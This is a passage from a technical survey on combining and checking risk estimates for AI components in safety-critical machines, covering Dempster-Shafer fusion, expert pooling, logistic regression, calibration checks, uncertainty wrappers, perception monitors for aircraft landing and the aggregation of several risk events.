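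Some recent methods apply opinions to claims rather than to counted outcomes. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, a violated safety indicator moves belief in a claim to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. This is a sensible way to make a violation count, but it is a policy choice rather than a statistical update, since one failure after thousands of successes would hardly change a beta distribution. *PaTAS* (2025) passes opinions about trust through a neural network. Its trust values, like RiskML's scores, must be compared with actual errors before they can be used as probabilities.

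### Dempster-Shafer theory

Sometimes the evidence points to a group of possibilities without distinguishing between them. For example, a voltage drop may show that either the camera or the radar has failed, but not which. *Dempster-Shafer theory* lets an analyst assign a share of the evidence, called *mass*, to "camera or radar" without dividing it between the two. The *belief* in a camera fault is the total mass that implies one, and its *plausibility* is all the mass that doesn't rule it out. People often read belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on the probability.

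*Dempster's rule* combines two sources by multiplying their masses in pairs and assigning each product to the outcomes compatible with both. It then discards the products for contradictory pairs and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1.

Suppose one monitor puts a mass of 0.8 on "hand present" and leaves 0.2 undecided, while another puts 0.3 on "no hand" and leaves 0.7 undecided:

| Combination | Product | After scaling |
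|---|---|---|
| Hand present | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.74 |
| No hand | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Undecided | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Contradiction | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | discarded |

The belief in a hand is 0.74 and its plausibility is 0.92. Splitting the undecided mass evenly gives a single figure of 0.83.

Lotfi Zadeh's counterexample to Dempster's rule involves two doctors who disagree about a patient, but the same problem can arise with two monitors on a machine. Suppose one monitor assigns 99% to a camera fault and 1% to a radar fault, while the other assigns 99% to a software fault and 1% to a radar fault. They overlap only on the radar fault, where the product of their values is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales the 0.0001 up to 1. The radar fault is then treated as certain, although each monitor assigned it only 1%.

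One reply is that the problem lies in the inputs. The first monitor gives a software fault a probability of zero, and the second gives a camera fault zero. If both are right, only a radar fault is possible. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the same inputs if the reports are independent and the three faults are equally likely beforehand. A small change to the inputs changes the result. If each monitor lowers its 99% to 98% and leaves that 1% undecided, Dempster's rule gives 49% for the camera, 49% for the software and 1.5% for the radar.

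Tammet and colleagues describe a setting in which the rule is exactly right for a yes-or-no question. Each source has either decisive evidence or none, and two sources can't have decisive evidence for opposite answers. On this reading, Zadeh's example requires assuming that 9,999 out of 10,000 cases can't occur.

Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the error was in how people had modelled the example. *Zadeh Example*, a documentation page for the R package dst, follows him and assumes only that at least one source is right, not that both are. In the machine example, this puts 98% on "camera or software" and 0.01% on the radar alone. *DSmT*, which proposes its own rules, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original unsolved.

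Another reply is to discount unreliable sources before combining them. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that this can help, but points out that two equally reliable sources can still conflict, and that analysts have no theory for judging beforehand when to trust the result.

Other rules keep the conflicting mass:

| Rule | What happens to the conflict | Result in the example |
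|---|---|---|
| Yager | becomes undecided | 99.99% undecided, 0.01% radar |
| Dubois and Prade | goes to the pair of faults in conflict | 98% "camera or software" |
| Proportional redistribution | returns to the two faults in proportion to their masses | 50% camera, 50% software, 0.03% radar |
| Simple average | does not arise | 49.5% camera, 49.5% software, 1% radar |

*Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* alone contains five versions of the third rule. Jøsang complained that researchers had spent 20 years on this one problem, and *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) has since added another variant. *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2025) uses Yager's rule to detect objects with lidar because its sources conflict strongly. The undecided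 mass is a good reason for a car to slow down, but it isn't a probability of failing to detect an object.

Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, tried to settle the matter with an electronic circuit. It has three lamps, one for each diagnosis. Each "doctor" sends 90% of its current through the lamp for its main diagnosis and 10% through the third lamp, which both share. With both doctors switched on, the lamps for the two main diagnoses each get about 45% of the total current and the third gets 10%, which agrees with averaging. This proves very little, because the circuit adds currents and would agree with averaging whatever was wrong with the patient. A real test would need many cases with known causes.

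Their other objection, which is more serious for risk estimates, is that Dempster's rule has no way to include an informative base rate. In the automated car example, the base rate is 1%, and each of two independent alarms alone raises the probability of the risk event to 9%. When both sound, the correct probability is 50%. If an analyst enters each report as 9% for the event and 91% against it, Dempster's rule returns 1%, as if neither alarm had sounded. Each report already includes the low base rate, so multiplying the reports counts it twice.

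### Fuzzy scores

Zadeh also introduced fuzzy sets, in which something can belong to a category to a degree. The earlier score for "dim", which is 0.5 at 300 lux, can be read as a degree of membership. It describes how well 300 lux fits the word, not a 50% chance that the hall is dim. The score is 0.5 even if the meter is perfectly accurate and there is no uncertainty about the light.

Fuzzy logic also combines values differently from probability theory. It usually takes the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or". At 300 lux, where "dim" and "not dim" each have a value of 0.5, "dim or not dim" therefore also gets 0.5, while its probability would be 100%.

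An analyst could use the membership to interpolate. If the risk is 0.5% in dim light and 0.1% in bright light, a membership of 0.5 would give 0.3%. But the analyst would be guessing that risk changes linearly with membership, which would be wrong if, for example, detection drops sharply only below 150 lux. Counting the risk events at around 300 lux would show the actual risk.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) makes better use of fuzzy categories. Its monitor learns readable rules for when a car's perception is unreliable, and the researchers then count how often errors occur under these rules. They excluded two of ten groups of conditions from the operational design domain. In the other eight, the rate of dangerous misperceptions was 0.23. A relevant situation occurs every 500 metres, or about 0.0022 times per image at 40 kilometres an hour and 10 images a second.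 The safety case assumes that every dangerous misperception in such a situation leads to a crash. Multiplying these figures gives an upper bound of about 18 crashes an hour. The true rate is presumably far lower, because the crash assumption is so pessimistic, but a bound this high can't support a claim that the car is safe. The readable rules are still useful for deciding where the car shouldn't drive.

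### When experts disagree

Return to the two engineers who put the miss rate in fog at 1% and 20%. The average of their estimates is 10.5%. This is called *linear pooling*. *Logarithmic pooling* averages the logarithms of the odds, which comes to the same as taking the square root of their product:

√(1/99 × 20/80) = 0.050, a probability of 4.8%

Both methods can give some experts more weight than others. If a machine has to stop when the probability exceeds 5%, the choice of method can determine whether it stops. Tammet and colleagues prove that at a threshold of 50%, the two methods always give the same decision for two equally weighted reports. A benchmark that only scores yes-or-no answers at that threshold therefore can't show which is better for safety work.

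Averaging the probabilities makes sense if one of the engineers is right and nobody knows which, perhaps because one has light mist in mind and the other dense fog. Averaging is also robust, because the average of two estimates is never less than half the higher one. Logarithmic pooling has no such limit. If the first engineer says one in a million instead of 1%, logarithmic pooling gives 0.05%, while the average stays at 10%. An estimate of zero forces the logarithmic result to zero, whatever the other engineer knows.

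Defenders of logarithmic pooling see this sensitivity as a strength. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that it gives weight to low probabilities and typically beats linear pooling on real data. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) interprets it as averaging the experts' evidence, which is reasonable if they have seen much the same evidence and read it differently. In forecasting tournaments, multiplying the averaged log-odds by a factor above 1 also helped. This moves the result away from 50%, and a factor of 1.5 would turn the 4.8% into 1.1%. Success in tournaments is weak support for doing this to the probability of a rare accident, where an estimate that is too low can lead to deaths.

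If the engineers have independent evidence, neither average is correct. Their odds should be multiplied and then divided once by the odds of the base rate they both started from:

| Shared base rate | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20% |
| 5% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 1% |

If the base rate is 1%, the first engineer's evidence has changed nothing, so the second engineer's 20% stands. If it is 20%, the second engineer's evidence has changed nothing, and the first engineer's 1% stands. The answer depends on the base rate, so the analyst has to ask which one each engineer started from.

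A short test may be better than any formula. Suppose the sensor finds all of 20 dummies in artificial fog. The probability of this result is 82% if the first engineer is right and 1.2% if the second is. If the analyst trusted both equally before the test, the weight on the second falls to 1.4%, and the weighted average of their estimates drops from 10.5% to 1.3%.

### Do these methods add anything to probability?

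For counted data, an opinion in subjective logic contains the same information as a beta distribution. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) describes this one-to-one match, which extends to more than two outcomes through the Dirichlet distribution, a generalisation of the beta. A sceptic can therefore say that subjective logic is ordinary statistics in another notation.

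Jøsang regards the match as an advantage because it gives the fusion rule a statistical foundation. Critics had complained that several conversions between opinions and distributions were in use. Van der Heijden and colleagues say this criticism deserves to be taken seriously, but they think Jøsang's 2016 textbook resolved the problem. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses the opinion notation to separate how strongly the evidence supports a claim from how much evidence there is. Herd and colleagues also find opinions easier to combine than full distributions.

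However, some combinations are only approximate. If two uncertain probabilities each have a beta distribution, their product generally does not, so a single opinion generally can't describe it exactly. A computer can estimate the whole distribution of the product in a fraction of a second by drawing both values many times and multiplying each pair.

Dempster-Shafer theory can assign probability to a group of causes without splitting it among them, which a single distribution over the causes can't do. Suppose the evidence puts 90% on "camera or software fault" and 10% on the radar. An analyst who knows that camera faults are three times as common as software faults, and that the evidence fits both equally well, can put the camera at 67.5%. Without that knowledge, the camera's probability could be anything from 0% to 90%, and a made-up split would hide this. A *credal set*, the set of all probability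 distributions the analyst considers possible, can express the same range. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) treats many other models of uncertainty as special cases of credal sets. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) argues that credal sets still can't express some things, such as how confident the analyst is in each distribution.

Whether the range matters depends on the decision. A robot arm should stop if either the camera or the software has failed, but a technician needs to know which one to replace.

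For most risk estimates, the assumptions about the data matter more than the choice of calculus. The improvement in Herd and colleagues' analysis came from splitting the data by situation. A separate beta distribution for each situation would have revealed their detector's poor performance in fog just as well as their opinions did.

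## Can the combination be learned from data, and how is it checked?

Counting failures separately in every combination of conditions takes a lot of data. *Logistic regression* needs less because it learns only one weight for each condition. It adds up the weights of the conditions present and converts the sum into a probability.

### Fog, darkness and their combination

Suppose an automated car's log records, for each encounter with a pedestrian, whether there was fog, whether it was dark and whether the car got too close. Logistic regression fits a formula for the natural logarithm of the odds, here with invented weights:

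log-odds = −4 + 1.5 × fog + 1.2 × dark + 1.0 × fog × dark

"Fog" and "dark" are 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)).

| Conditions | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Fog | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Dark | −2.8 | 5.7% |
| Both | −0.3 | 43% |

Adding a term to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so fog alone multiplies them by 4.5 and darkness alone by 3.3. The last term is an *interaction*, which applies only when both conditions hold and multiplies the odds by another 2.7. Without it, the probability in fog and darkness together would be 21% instead of 43%.

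A formula without interactions has the same form as naive Bayes, but the two methods find their weights differently. Naive Bayes measures each indicator on its own. Logistic regression chooses all the weights together, to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. If two alarms always sound together, their weights add up to what one alarm would get alone, so the regression doesn't count the same fog twice. (The data can't determine how the two alarms share the weight, which matters if one of them later breaks.)

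Features can also be continuous. ReSonAte's sigmoid is a logistic regression with a single feature, and BMW's framework uses a related regression to predict detection distances. The analyst still has to choose the form of each feature. If the analyst enters illuminance in lux, an increase from 100 to 200 lux has the same effect as one from 9,000 to 9,100. If the analyst enters its logarithm instead, every halving of the light has the same effect, which is more plausible for a camera.

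Estimating an interaction takes a lot of data. Suppose the log has 10,000 encounters, 5% in fog and 20% in the dark, independently of each other. Only 100 encounters are then in foggy darkness. The standard error of the interaction is about 0.3, so its 95% range runs from 0.4 to 1.6. With a tenth of the data, the range would be −0.9 to 2.9, and the engineer couldn't tell whether the interaction exists. An engineer who leaves out the interaction and refits the other weights gets a probability of 32% for foggy darkness, and 10% instead of 7.6% for fog in daylight.

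Because risk events are rare, engineers often keep all of them but only a sample of the harmless encounters. Keeping one harmless encounter in ten makes the predicted odds of a risk event ten times too high under all conditions. This adds 2.3 to the constant and leaves the weights unchanged, so subtracting 2.3 corrects the model.

### Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes

A model can fit its own data well and fail on new data, so it should be checked on encounters that weren't used to fit it. For a *reliability curve*, the analyst groups these encounters by predicted probability and plots how often the event occurred in each group against the predicted probability. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

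Overall calibration is a weak requirement because a model can meet it without distinguishing high-risk encounters from low-risk ones. In the log of 10,000 encounters, about 319 lead to the risk event. A model that assigns a probability of 3.2% to every encounter is therefore calibrated overall, although the true risk ranges from 1.8% to 43%.

Checking each condition separately may not be enough either. The model without the interaction gives these totals:

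| Encounters | Number | Predicted events | Actual events |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 319 | 319 |
| All in fog | 500 | 73 | 73 |
| All in the dark | 2,000 | 151 | 151 |
| Fog in daylight | 400 | 41 | 30 |
| Fog in the dark | 100 | 32 | 43 |

The predicted and recorded totals agree in the first three rows because logistic regression makes them equal for every condition that has its own weight. Only the rows for combinations show that the model underestimates the number of events in foggy darkness by a quarter. A reliability curve would also show the error here, since the model predicts 32% for no other group. With a dozen features, the model could predict 32% for less dangerous encounters too, which could hide the error in the curve.

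The *Brier score* condenses the check into one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A stated 10% adds 0.01 when nothing happens and 0.81 when the event occurs, so lower scores are better. Analysts can split the score into three parts:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

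The variance depends only on how common the event is. The resolution is high if the model separates dangerous cases from harmless ones, and the unreliability is high if its probabilities don't match the observed frequencies.

For rare events, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a good model from a useless one. On the robot cell's log, a model that assigns the event a probability of 0.5% in dim light and 0.1% in bright light scores 0.00179, while a model that always assigns zero scores 0.00180. The log-likelihood, which was used to validate ReSonAte, would rule out the second model after a single event.

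Acting on a risk estimate can also distort its comparison with outcomes. If a car brakes whenever the estimated risk reaches 40%, few of those encounters end badly, and a correct estimate looks much too high. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't necessarily show that the braking was needed. Someone has to simulate what would have happened without it, and the result depends on the simulation used. Herd and colleagues mention collecting data in *shadow mode*, where the component runs during operation but doesn't influence the machine.

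### What no events can prove

If the risk event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, which for large n is about

3/n

Showing that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without an event. If one event occurs, it takes about 470,000. At 99.99% confidence and with no events, it takes 920,000.

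The bound holds for the tested mix of conditions. If 1% of the 300,000 trials were in fog, the bound for fog is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is a hundred times the overall bound.

The trials also have to be independent, which video frames are not. Suppose the 300,000 trials are frames showing 1,000 people, 300 frames each, and that a detector's misses of the same person have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for overlapping measurements, each person counts as about two independent trials. The bound is then about 0.15%, 150 times what it would be if all the frames were independent. Salako and Muhammad likewise call independence "only approximate, at best" for a monitor's successive decisions.

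According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of showing no failures. This is easily mistaken for the probability that the rate is below the bound, which depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumption when there are few or no failures. In the paper's method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, analysts state only beliefs they can justify and then use the least favourable starting distribution that fits them.

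In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Bayesian methods, like classical ones, required an impractical number of miles of road tests on whole cars to show that the rate of fatal accidents is low enough.

Salako and Muhammad show that assessors can make dangerously optimistic claims from a log with too little detail, even when they try to use it cautiously. In their example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses. A coarser log might record only that there were four failures.

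### Uncertainty wrappers

An *uncertainty wrapper* applies such bounds to single conditions. It estimates how likely an AI component is to be wrong at a given moment, without using information from inside the component. Kläs and Sembach of Fraunhofer IESE introduced the method in 2019.

Engineers first train a decision tree that sorts cases by features such as rain, blur or distance, so that cases in the same leaf (the end of a branch) have a similar failure rate. They then run a second set of data through the tree, in which conditions occur as often as in actual use, and count the failures in each leaf. From these counts they calculate an upper bound on each leaf's failure rate, usually at 99.9% or 99.99% confidence. For example, a leaf with 200 cases and no failures gets a bound of 3.4% at 99.9% confidence.

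In operation, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current conditions and reports that leaf's bound. Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* gives three possible reports for the same detected speed limit sign: less than 0.2%, less than 1.7% and less than 100%. The last presumably applies to a car outside the area the component was built for.

The bounds cover only inputs within the intended scope, so the calculation needs a separate term for the rest. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, assume the worst case, that the component always fails outside its scope:

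failure probability ≤ bound from testing × (1 − share outside scope) + share outside scope

Their example is a component that may miss at most 0.2% of German stop signs without a warning. With 100,000 test images and 99.99% confidence, it passes if it misses fewer than 149. Each further consideration changes the bound that the test has to achieve:

| Consideration, added to those above it | Required bound |
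|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the scope | 0.15% |
| A monitor detects at least 30% of the misses | 0.21% |
| GPS detects most trips outside Germany | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test images have a wrong label | 0.15% |

Wrong labels have a large effect because a mislabelled image can hide a miss. With testing alone, a label error rate of 0.1% lowers the permitted number of misses from 148 to 63. The share of use outside the scope is the least reliable number in the calculation, because it has to come partly from expert judgement.

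### How well do the wrappers work?

In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) tested an uncertainty wrapper on a pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator, with weather based on ten years of German records. The wrapper's failure probabilities typically differed from the observed failure frequencies by about 2.6 percentage points, and were almost always higher than them.

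A tree's estimate can jump when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, so Gerber and colleagues also tried five smoother methods. A random forest, which averages many trees, had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 compared with 0.122) but was far more overconfident in the published breakdown.

That breakdown may overstate the unreliability of the smooth methods. It appears to compare probabilities with outcomes among cases that received exactly the same value, and a smooth method gives nearly every case its own value. The observed frequency in a group of one case is either 0% or 100%, so almost the entire Brier score is counted as unreliability. One smooth method has a Brier score of 0.16239 and an unreliability of 0.16238, which fits this explanation. Grouping similar values, as in a reliability curve, would be a better test.

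A later version uses several successive inputs. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, had a neural network classify traffic signs as a car approached them. They added rain, darkness, dirt on the lens and other defects to real photographs. The network was wrong on 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over all images of the sign so far reduced the error rate to 3.7% by the tenth image.

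Successive errors aren't independent, because a dirty lens stays dirty from one image to the next. Groß and colleagues compared four ways of combining the uncertainties of the single images into one for the vote:

| Method | Brier score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 0.049 | far too confident |
| Take the lowest | 0.048 | slightly too confident |
| Take the highest | 0.059 | far too cautious |
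| New tree with features of the whole series | 0.036 | no measurable overconfidence |

The new tree learns from features such as the share of earlier images that agree with the vote. It could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72% in two thirds of cases. Multiplying the uncertainties had a better Brier score than taking the highest, although it is more dangerous. The Brier score alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a safety monitor.

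The stated confidence of 99.9% is probably too high because it assumes independent cases. The calibration images came from 392 series, each showing one sign, and the researchers used every series 28 times with different simulated defects. A leaf with 200 images may therefore contain far fewer than 200 different signs.

A tree also has many bounds that can fail. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) handles such cases by adding up the chances of failure. If a tree has 30 leaves and each leaf's bound holds with 99.9% probability, all the bounds hold with a probability of at least 97%. At 95% each, one or two of them would probably be too low.

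A more serious problem is that a leaf can mix safe and dangerous cases. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 cases per leaf. If the figures for fog and darkness described a detector's failures, the 100 cases in foggy darkness would be too few for their own leaf. In a leaf for all 500 foggy cases, the bound would be about 20%, which is correct for the leaf as a whole but less than half the true 43% in foggy darkness.

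*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies wrappers outside road traffic, to blood cell classification, using features that describe the other cells in the same sample.

### Is LADRI's output a probability?

*LADRI* ("learning-based dynamic risk indicator"; Patel and Liggesmeyer, 2024) uses a neural network to rate the danger of a whole driving situation rather than the errors of one component. The network rates how severe the harm could be and how well people could control the situation, using data from radar, lidar, pedal and wheel-speed sensors and features such as distance, traffic density and time to collision. The published results also show a hazard stage modelled on the hazard analysis in ISO 26262.

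Patel and Liggesmeyer show two simulated scenarios, both with sensible results. In one, a car following another at 60 kilometres an hour accelerates unintentionally, and the situation becomes critical sooner when the acceleration is stronger. In the other, a car brakes on a motorway for no reason, and the stage rises when the car behind is driving at the same speed.

But the stages aren't probabilities. They have no unit, such as per hour or per encounter, and they also reflect severity. Patel and Liggesmeyer publish no reliability curve or collision frequencies for the stages. If the network assigned 80% to "critical", that would be the probability of a label rather than of a collision, much like the ratings in the RISCOSS network. To turn a stage into the probability of a collision, an analyst would have to count how often that stage led to a collision, as with RiskML's scores.

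Other driving indicators have the same gap. Time to collision, for example, assumes that both vehicles keep their current speed. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that such measures rely mainly on their assumptions rather than on calibration against recorded collisions.

A detector's own confidence cannot replace a combined estimate of risk. In the robot tests reported in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), confidence explained 9% of the variation in the system's risk score, while distance to the nearest obstacle explained 37%. Confidence even tended to be higher when the risk score was higher, perhaps because nearby objects are easier to recognise.

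### When conditions change after deployment

If only the mix of conditions changes, the analyst needs only the new share of each condition, as when the robot cell moved to the night factory. If the risk within a condition changes, for example because the camera lens has become scratched, the estimate stays wrong until the analyst corrects it using new outcomes.

A change in the base rate also changes the probability of failure after an alarm. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a failure predictor for robot control models. Its alarm threshold guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of failures detected early. Suppose the rates are 10% and 80%. If the robot fails in 20% of its tasks, the probability of failure after an alarm is 67%. If it later fails in only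 2%, that probability drops to 14%, even though both guarantees still hold.

Some conditions will be entirely new. Kläs and colleagues assume that the share of use outside the scope grows over time, as stop signs change and cars cross into France. In their example, once undetected use outside the scope reaches 0.2%, it exhausts the permitted failure probability, so even a perfect test result would not be enough.

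Software can look for unfamiliar inputs, but Kläs and colleagues doubt that anyone can say how many it catches. Engineers can measure its false alarms on familiar data, but they can't collect a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) nevertheless propose a number for this purpose in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, and Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* demonstrates it on traffic signs. To use the number in a risk calculation, engineers would still need to compare it with actual failures on unfamiliar inputs.

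New combinations of familiar conditions are harder to notice. If the car's log contained foggy days and clear nights but no foggy nights, the regression would have no data on the interaction. With the interaction term at zero, it would still return 21% for a foggy night, with no sign that this is an extrapolation. An opinion in subjective logic about foggy nights would have an uncertainty of 1. A simpler safeguard is to report the number of recorded cases for the current combination with every estimate.

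### Three monitors for landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, April 2026) compares three kinds of monitor on a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checks the operating conditions, here whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the normal approach. The second checks whether the image resembles the training images in brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges. The third compares values inside the network with those seen during correct detections.

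The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The figures are shares of all images:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Input image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network's behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

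Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch about half of the errors. They also say that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in a safety-critical system.

Together, the three monitors are not much better than random rejection. They reject 41% of the images and catch errors in 9.7% of all images, while rejecting 41% at random would have caught errors in 8.2%. Among the images that pass all three monitors, the network is still wrong on 18%, compared with 20% without any monitor. An alarm from the behaviour monitor multiplies the odds that the network is wrong by 2.4, but an alarm from either the operating-conditions monitor or the input monitor multiplies them by only 1.1.

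The researchers then degraded the images. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29% of images, and the input monitor caught nearly all of these errors because it rejected 95% of the images. A medium level of frosted-glass blur was more dangerous because the network was wrong on 39% of images and the input and behaviour monitors together missed most of the errors.

With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The behaviour monitor raised an alarm for 6% of the errors and 46% of the correct results, which gives its alarm a factor of about 0.12. An analyst who used the factor of 2.4 from the clean images would raise the estimated probability of an error after an alarm, when they should lower it. The monitor probably missed most of the errors because it examines the values behind each detected runway, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds none. In this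 test, the input monitor would have prevented the analyst's mistake because it rejected all of these images.

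## How are several risk events reduced to one estimate?

Each calculation so far estimates one risk event, but most machines have several. Suppose that in the robot cell the distance becomes too small in 2% of encounters and the arm drops an object in 3%. (These numbers are invented.) Whoever decides whether the cell may run would like a single figure for both.

The simplest one is the probability that at least one of the two events occurs:

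P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The formula subtracts the last term because the sum double-counts encounters in which both events occur. If the events are independent, both occur in 2% × 3% = 0.06% of encounters, and at least one occurs in 4.9%. An OR gate in a fault tree makes the same calculation.

An analyst who doesn't know how the events depend on each other can still set bounds on the probability that at least one occurs. If they never occur in the same encounter, the probability is 5%. If the distance becomes too small only when the arm also drops something, the 3% already includes the 2%, so the probability is 3%. Whatever the dependence, the probability lies between 3% and 5%. In general, the lower bound is the largest of the separate probabilities, and the upper bound is their sum or 100%, whichever is smaller.

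| Events with a probability of 2% each | Lower bound | If independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| 100 | 2% | 87% | 100% |

The gap between the bounds widens as the list of events gets longer. With a hundred events, an analyst who knows only the separate probabilities knows almost nothing about the combined probability. For a short list of rare events, the sum is a good cautious estimate. The probabilities must be in the same unit, so 2% per encounter and 3% per shift can't go into the same formula.

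### One situation, several events

Events on such a list often share a situation. Dim light makes it harder for the camera to see the operator's hand, and also harder to see the object that the arm has to grip. Suppose one encounter in five is dim, and the two events are independent within each light level:

| Light | Distance too small | Object dropped | At least one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
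| Dim | 8% | 11% | 18% | 0.88% |
| Bright | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| All | 2% | 3% | 4.8% | 0.18% |

The shared cause slightly lowers the probability of at least one event, from 4.9% to 4.8%, because more of the events fall into the same encounters. But it triples the probability of both, from 0.06% to 0.18%. Assuming independence is therefore fairly harmless if any single event is enough to stop the line, but it dangerously underestimates the risk if the disaster requires both events to occur together.

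*A Risk Aggregation Approach to Support Risk Assessment* (Barker, Groom and Hogan, 2025) describes how banks combined the default risks of many debts using a Gaussian copula, which BMW's framework also uses for linked driving conditions. The banks represented all the dependence between debts with a single parameter. This failed to capture how defaults depended on each other, and misuse of the formula contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

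Repeated attempts at the same thing can also depend on each other. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the example of an AI model that detects phishing attacks. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds would be 63%. But attackers learn from their failures. If their chance of success rises steadily from 1% to 3% over the 100 attempts, the probability is about 87%.

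### Adding up the harm

The probability of at least one event treats a dropped object and a crushed hand alike. To include severity, analysts usually calculate the *expected harm*:

expected harm = P(A) × harm of A + P(B) × harm of B + …

If too small a distance causes 10 units of harm on average and a dropped object causes 1, the expected harm is 2% × 10 + 3% × 1 = 0.23 units per encounter. This sum is correct even if the events are dependent, as long as their harms add up when both occur.

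The harms from two events may not simply add up. Suppose an operator tends to grab at a falling object, so an encounter with both events causes an extra 100 units. If the events are independent, this adds 0.06 and brings the total to 0.29. The total is 0.41 with the shared dim light, and 2.23 if the distance becomes too small only when something falls.

An analyst can also count the same harm twice, which makes the total too high. For example, if the analyst lists poor AI quality as a separate risk event, injuries from a badly trained classifier may count under both that event and insufficient distance.

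A bigger objection is that very different risks can have the same expected harm. A 1 in 1,000 chance of one death and a 1 in a million chance of 1,000 deaths both come to 0.001 expected deaths. Many people consider the second worse. Barker and colleagues use an index that reflects this:

index = sum of frequency × deaths^1.4

The exponent, which the British safety regulator recommends, gives the larger accident about 16 times the weight of the smaller one in this example. With an exponent of 1, the index is the ordinary expected harm. The choice of exponent is a value judgement, and the result depends heavily on it.

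Expected harm also doesn't show who bears the risk. The expected number of deaths per year is the same whether ten workers each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death or one worker faces a 1 in 10,000 chance and the other nine face none. British regulation limits both the risk to a specific person and the risk of accidents that harm many people, so expected harm alone can't show whether a machine complies.

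For these reasons, some analysts report the whole distribution. For deaths, they can plot how often accidents with at least 1, 10 or 100 deaths occur, which distinguishes the two risks of 0.001. Others keep the events separate, as BMW's engineers do when they give each scenario its own share of the permitted risk.

### Two ships with one number each

Barker and colleagues tried out their index on invented risks for a ship with a crew and a ship without one. They had only bands to work with, such as "1 to 10 deaths", so each total is a range. These are the upper ends, multiplied by 1,000:

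| Risks included | Crewed ship | Uncrewed ship |
|---|---|---|
| Four safety risks | 3.4 | 0.0016 |
| Ten safety, environmental and operational risks | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| The same ten, adjusted for dependence | 28 | 6.8 |

From the first row to the last, the uncrewed ship looks far better than the crewed ship, then worse, then better again. In the last row, the researchers raised the likelihood of one of the crewed ship's risks by two bands because another risk makes it more likely. They also raised the consequence of one of the uncrewed ship's risks by one band.

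The ten risks were of three types, so they all had to be expressed as deaths before they could be added up. About four fifths of the uncrewed ship's total of 6.4 comes from two risks, a restriction on its operations for environmental reasons and a withdrawal for repairs in a naval base. The conversion counts each as equivalent to an accident with 1 to 10 deaths. A reader who sees only the total could conclude that the uncrewed ship is more dangerous, although hardly anybody would get hurt.

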